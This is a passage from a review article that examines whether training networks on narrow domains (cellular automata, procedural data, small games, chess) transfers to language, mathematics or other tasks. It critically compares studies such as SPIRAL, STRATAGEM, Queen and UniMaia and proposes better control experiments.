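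It is also harder to tell where a concept came from. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaFold2 learned from data that people had collected, and the sequence alignments it takes as input contain evolutionary clues to a protein's structure. A probe that predicts contacts between residues from the network's trunk may be detecting information that was already in the alignment, so it needs to be compared with a baseline fitted to the alignment alone.

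## Does training in one narrow domain help outside it?

AlphaFold2's activations help predict how proteins move, and training on Othello moves helps a network learn to count discs. These new tasks still concern proteins and Othello, so a gain on an unrelated task would be better evidence that narrow training can build something general.

Researchers have studied this with three kinds of experiment, which test different things. Some train a new network on data generated by simple rules, then move it to language or chess to test whether anything it learned carries over. Others train a finished language model further on games, which may bring out knowledge the model already had. A few connect a chess network to a language model, which tests whether the language model can use the chess network's concepts, but not whether the chess network has any ability outside chess.

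### From rows of cells to chess moves

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step. A cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. This is Rule 110:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

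If cells beyond the edges count as 0, the row 00010 becomes 00110, then 01110, then 11010. There are 256 such rules, because each of the eight patterns can produce a 0 or a 1. Some rules soon produce only blank rows, some settle into repeating patterns, some look random, and a few, such as Rule 110, produce complex structures.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained separate copies of the language model GPT-2, each on a single rule and without any text. They then froze the layers and trained only new input and output layers for each of three tasks. Two were puzzles that required continuing a pattern of changing shapes, and the third was predicting the next move in chess games between strong players.

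Networks trained on more complex rules generally learned the puzzles faster and predicted more chess moves correctly. Some random-looking rules gave worse results. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best training data is hard but possible to predict.

Because the layers are frozen, any advantage has to come from what the network learned on its rule. But the correlation compares rules with one another. A rule that turns every row blank gives a network almost nothing to learn and may damage it, so part of the pattern could reflect harm from simple rules rather than help from complex ones. The researchers also tested a network with random weights. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues describe the improvement in chess as modest.

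### Which layers carry the benefit

Shinnick and colleagues studied what such training teaches and where the network stores it. They used *procedural data*, sequences that a short program can generate, such as nested brackets, copied lists or lists with the repeats removed. They trained tiny two-layer transformers on one kind of data, then trained them further on simple tasks. In the recall task, for example, the network reads 30 labelled items and must return the one that matches a given label.

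They also transferred parts of a network separately, replacing the rest with random weights. The table gives the average accuracy in percent after the further training. One result, for untrained networks, comes from a longer follow-up study, *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026).

| Starting weights | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
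| Random | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Repeat removal, whole network | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Repeat removal, attention layers only | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| Rule 110, whole network | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Attention layers from repeat removal, feed-forward layers from Rule 110 | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

Reversed addition writes the digits from right to left, so the network can carry as it goes. Starting from a whole network trained to remove repeats gave much worse results on this task than starting from random weights, even though it helped with sorting. For recall, the trained attention layers were very useful, but transferring the feed-forward layers with them cancelled most of the benefit. The same happened with networks trained to copy lists, where transferring only the attention layers raised recall from 18.8% to 99.0%. Individual runs varied widely, so the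 exact figures matter less than these large differences.

The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the procedural sequences, which keeps the same symbols but destroys their order. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer also removed most of it, though sorting kept some. This suggests the benefit doesn't come merely from the weights being a suitable size.

### A short warm-up before language

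Jiang and colleagues then trained larger models on procedural data before ordinary text, code and mathematics. After a warm-up on 2.1 million procedural tokens, a model reached its usual accuracy on web text with 55% of the usual 655 million tokens, or about 295 million fewer. Models needed 67% of the usual tokens for code and 86% for mathematics. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters also benefited, though these are still small by current standards.

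*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a richer source of data. The automata run on a 12×12 grid with ten possible values per cell, and a small network with random weights sets a new rule for each sequence. The language model therefore has to infer each rule from the preceding grids and can't rely on memorising one.

After training on 164 million tokens of this data, models with up to three billion parameters learned text, code and mathematics about 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Their final *perplexity* was typically 4% to 6% lower. A perplexity of 10 means a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The automata also worked better as a warm-up than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

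The effect on reasoning was less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. Scores on a programming test did not improve significantly.

The two teams disagree about which layers help with language. Jiang and colleagues transferred one type of layer at a time and found that feed-forward layers helped more with natural language, while attention layers helped more with pure code. Lee and colleagues transferred the whole network and then reset one part at a time. Resetting the attention layers did the most damage for both text and code, while resetting the feed-forward layers improved results for text. The different warm-up data may explain the disagreement. The difference in methods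 may also matter, because a layer that helps when transferred alone may hurt when combined with others.

Training on more procedural data did not reliably increase the gain. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between the amount of data and the gain, and for Lee and colleagues' ten-valued automata the gain peaked at an intermediate amount. This suggests that the networks learn general operations early, such as finding an earlier item that matches the current one, and that further training on the same data adds little. Lee and colleagues found 22 times as many attention heads that find matching earlier tokens in their trained networks as in untrained ones. Untrained networks are a weak baseline, however, because many kinds of sequence training would probably produce such heads.

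These results show that narrow data with no factual content can help a network learn language. They are much weaker evidence about whether expertise in one domain helps outside it, because the useful warm-ups are short and every weight can change again during language training. A strong chess network has had far more training on a single task, and its weights may be much harder to adapt.

### Three small games and mathematics tests

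In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues started with language models already trained on a lot of mathematical text. They trained them further on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, in which two players each get one card from a three-card deck. The model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and learned only from who won.

A win is easier in some roles than in others, so the training signal for each game is

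A = R − b

Here R is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and b is the recent average of R for that role in that game. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out any reasoning.

The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics. For comparison, they trained copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

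| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The large gains are all in *base models*, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or solve problems step by step. The last two models had already had such training and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Much of the base models' improvement may therefore come from learning to work through a question and give a usable answer, which other kinds of training also teach.

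Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, nearly as much as training on all three games together. The game has only three cards and contains very little mathematics, so it more likely strengthened habits that the model could apply to mathematics it already knew than taught it to solve competition problems.

Liu and colleagues' examples fit this explanation. In poker, the model compares folding, which loses one chip, with calling on a hopeless card, which loses two. In mathematics, it solves m² + 2·3ⁿ = m(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) by trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The model goes through cases in both, but in mathematics it must also solve a quadratic equation for each n, a skill it can't learn from poker. Another language model classified the written reasoning and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of late games and 71% of late mathematics solutions.

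To test whether almost any reward would bring out what the base model could already do, the researchers trained a copy against an opponent that moved at random, and its performance collapsed. Copies trained against a fixed language model improved at first and then stopped improving. These controls show that the quality of the games matters, but not that the games taught new reasoning, because a useful reward could also work by selecting the best of the model's existing habits. A stronger control would use the same amount of training to reward clear, complete answers to easy questions unrelated to games.

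### Rewarding reasoning that should transfer

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, continued this work with the same three games and Qwen3-4B-Base. They worried that a model could win through rules such as "a king beats a queen", which are useless elsewhere. They therefore had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in a sample of the games and changed the training signal to

A′ = A·φ + 0.2·ψ

The grade φ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for general reasoning, such as comparing expected gains. The grade ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning gets deeper and stays coherent during the game. A win with A = 0.6, φ = 0.5 and ψ = 1 would count as 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

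The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 20%, and its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Each year's test has only 30 problems, so each gain amounts to three more correct answers. The model also improved by about ten percentage points on a programming test.

The new grades make it harder to attribute improvements to the games, because GPT-4 already recognises good mathematical reasoning and the smaller model can learn some of that judgement from its grades. Feng and colleagues also reran the original SPIRAL method with its published code. On AMC-23, another competition test, the trained model scored 45%, below the untrained model's 50%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The two teams prompted and scored the models differently, and the size of the original gains evidently depends on such details.

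### A small chess model that beats larger ones

It makes sense to check what chess training teaches a language model about chess before asking whether it improves the model's reasoning elsewhere. In *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), Tang trained KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters, only on positions and their best moves. KinGPT found the right move in 84.6% of positions from checkmate puzzles, compared with 27.9% for ChessGPT, a three-billion-parameter language model further trained on chess games, puzzles and websites. KinGPT also did better than C1-4B, a more recent chess-trained language model, on puzzles covering 20 themes.

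ChessGPT's performance also seems to depend heavily on the test. Its developers reported that accuracy rose from 26.5% to 71.4% when the prompt included an evaluation of the position. In Tang's test, a similar hint raised it only from 27.9% to 30.5%.

The comparison suggests that a high score on these puzzles doesn't require broad knowledge or an ability to explain chess. Tang goes further, concluding that pattern-matching largely explains the good puzzle scores of chess-trained language models. But KinGPT's success doesn't show how the other models choose their moves, and a small specialist doesn't necessarily rely on patterns alone. KinGPT also had the advantage of training on over 13 million positions from the same puzzle collection as the test, though none of the test positions were among them.

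The study didn't test mathematics, so it doesn't directly contradict SPIRAL. But it shows why a better score within a game can't replace a test outside it.

### Queen, a language model that reads Leela

Earlier attempts to train language models directly on chess had mostly produced modest players. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, instead gave a language model access to a Leela network. Without a tree search, their system, Queen, recommends a move, predicts how the game will continue and explains why.

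Queen has three parts. A Leela network with 240 million parameters evaluates the position. SmolLM3, a general language model with three billion parameters, writes the text. New attention layers with about 470 million parameters connect the two. As the language model writes each word, these layers let it use Leela's activations for the 64 squares, with earlier Leela layers feeding earlier layers of the language model.

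The training had three stages:

1. Leela and the language model stayed frozen while the bridge learned to answer questions about positions, such as which pieces are on the g-file or which could give check. Later questions described up to eight moves and asked about the resulting position.
2. The system learned to write explanations from about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models.
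3. In each of seven rounds, Queen suggested three moves and analysed the position after each. Another language model combined the three analyses into one explanation, Stockfish filtered out those that led to worse play, and Queen trained on the rest.

After the first stage, the system correctly answered 99.97% of questions about the pieces on the current board and 96.1% of the hardest questions, which were about possible moves in future positions. The last stage resembles AlphaZero's training but uses written analyses of three moves instead of the tree search.

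The paper rates each system on the Lichess scale. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) gives the paper's figure for Leela alone.

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network alone | 2987 |
| Queen after all three stages | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Queen after the second stage | 1782 |
| Second stage, without Leela | 514 |
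| Second stage, with Leela but without the questions | 514 |

### Where Queen's chess skill lies

The version without Leela, rated 514, should be compared with the 1782 rating rather than 2697, because it never went through the seven final rounds. Its true strength could also be lower than 514, which is the rating assigned to a system that loses all 32 of its test games.

Even so, the version with Leela did much better. It avoided a serious mistake on the first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles, compared with 9.7% for the version without Leela, which received a complete written description of the board and the same questions. The version that kept Leela but skipped the questions did so in only 1.3%. Leela's activations were therefore very useful, but the language model could not use them until the bridge had learned to interpret them.

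This is some of the best evidence that a specialist's representations are reusable, because a very different network uses them for a task Leela was never trained to do. However, removing Leela also removed the bridge and its 470 million adjustable parameters. A better control would connect the same bridge to a Leela network with random weights, much as other researchers tested their probes on a version of Othello-GPT with random weights.

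The source of the 915 points gained in the final rounds is less clear. The language model and the bridge may have become better at extracting Leela's knowledge, or they may have learned chess themselves from more than 150,000 Stockfish-filtered examples per round. Removing Leela after the last round, and training the rest for equally long, would help separate these explanations. Bhaskar and colleagues ran this comparison only at the earlier stage because the final rounds are expensive.

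Another experiment tested whether Queen merely copies Leela's choice and adds a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. This rules out exact copying, but it doesn't establish that Queen makes independent judgements, because an inaccurate copy would also often choose differently when several moves are almost equally good.

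Queen's explanations are less reliable than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations' use of chess ideas at 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.30 for Gemini's explanations and 3.61 for Sol's own. Sol may have favoured its own style, and no human players took part in the grading. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that Queen sometimes describes tactics that aren't on the board, and that training it on its own explanations can spread such errors.

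The ratings are also imprecise because each system played 32 games. Ignoring draws, Queen's rating has a standard error of roughly 80 points, so its drop from 2539 to 2434 during the final rounds may be chance. The gap between Queen and the general language models is too large to be chance.

Bhaskar and colleagues suggest using the same method in robotics and computer use, but they tested it only in chess. Queen shows that a general language model can use a specialist system's knowledge within that system's domain, but it provides no evidence that Leela's chess training helps with anything else.

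### Steering Leela with a written request

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) passes information from language into a frozen Leela network. A user can ask for a particular opening or for play at a certain rating, and the system predicts the move a human would make in that situation.

Each frozen layer Bₙ receives the previous layer's activations h plus a correction r:

hₙ = Bₙ(hₙ₋₁ + rₙ₋₁)

A second set of layers computes the corrections from the activations and the request. The corrections start at zero, so the system initially plays exactly like Leela, and training on human games then teaches it when to choose a different move from Leela's. Siu and Istead report that the predicted moves change smoothly with the requested rating. Their largest improvement during development came from adding corrections throughout the network instead of connecting the text at a single point.

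UniMaia shows that Leela's representations can support human-like play as well as strong play, without any change to Leela's weights. But the new task is close to the old one, because both involve assigning probabilities to chess moves. The added layers can also learn about human play, and the part that processes the request comes from ChessGPT, which had already been trained on chess. As with Queen, a comparison with a copy that has random weights in place of Leela's would show how much Leela contributes.

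### Training a game network on unrelated tasks

None of these studies trains a strong chess or Go network further on arithmetic, logic puzzles or text. Zhang and colleagues tested transfer into chess rather than out of it, and SPIRAL's models learned language long before they learned games. Transfer between board games, which sometimes fails even when the games are similar, doesn't show whether game training helps outside games.

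A fair test would give the chess network new input and output layers, train it further, and compare it with a network of the same design that starts from random weights and gets the same further training. A second comparison network should first train on chess positions paired with scrambled moves, so that it gets as much training as the chess network but has no useful game to learn. Researchers would also need to transfer the attention and feed-forward layers separately, since Shinnick and colleagues found cases where transferring the whole network hid almost all of the benefit.

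The most informative comparison might be with a network pretrained only briefly on sorting or removing repeats. If the chess network learned arithmetic or language no faster than that one, its advantage over random weights would probably come from the same elementary operations rather than from its expertise in chess.
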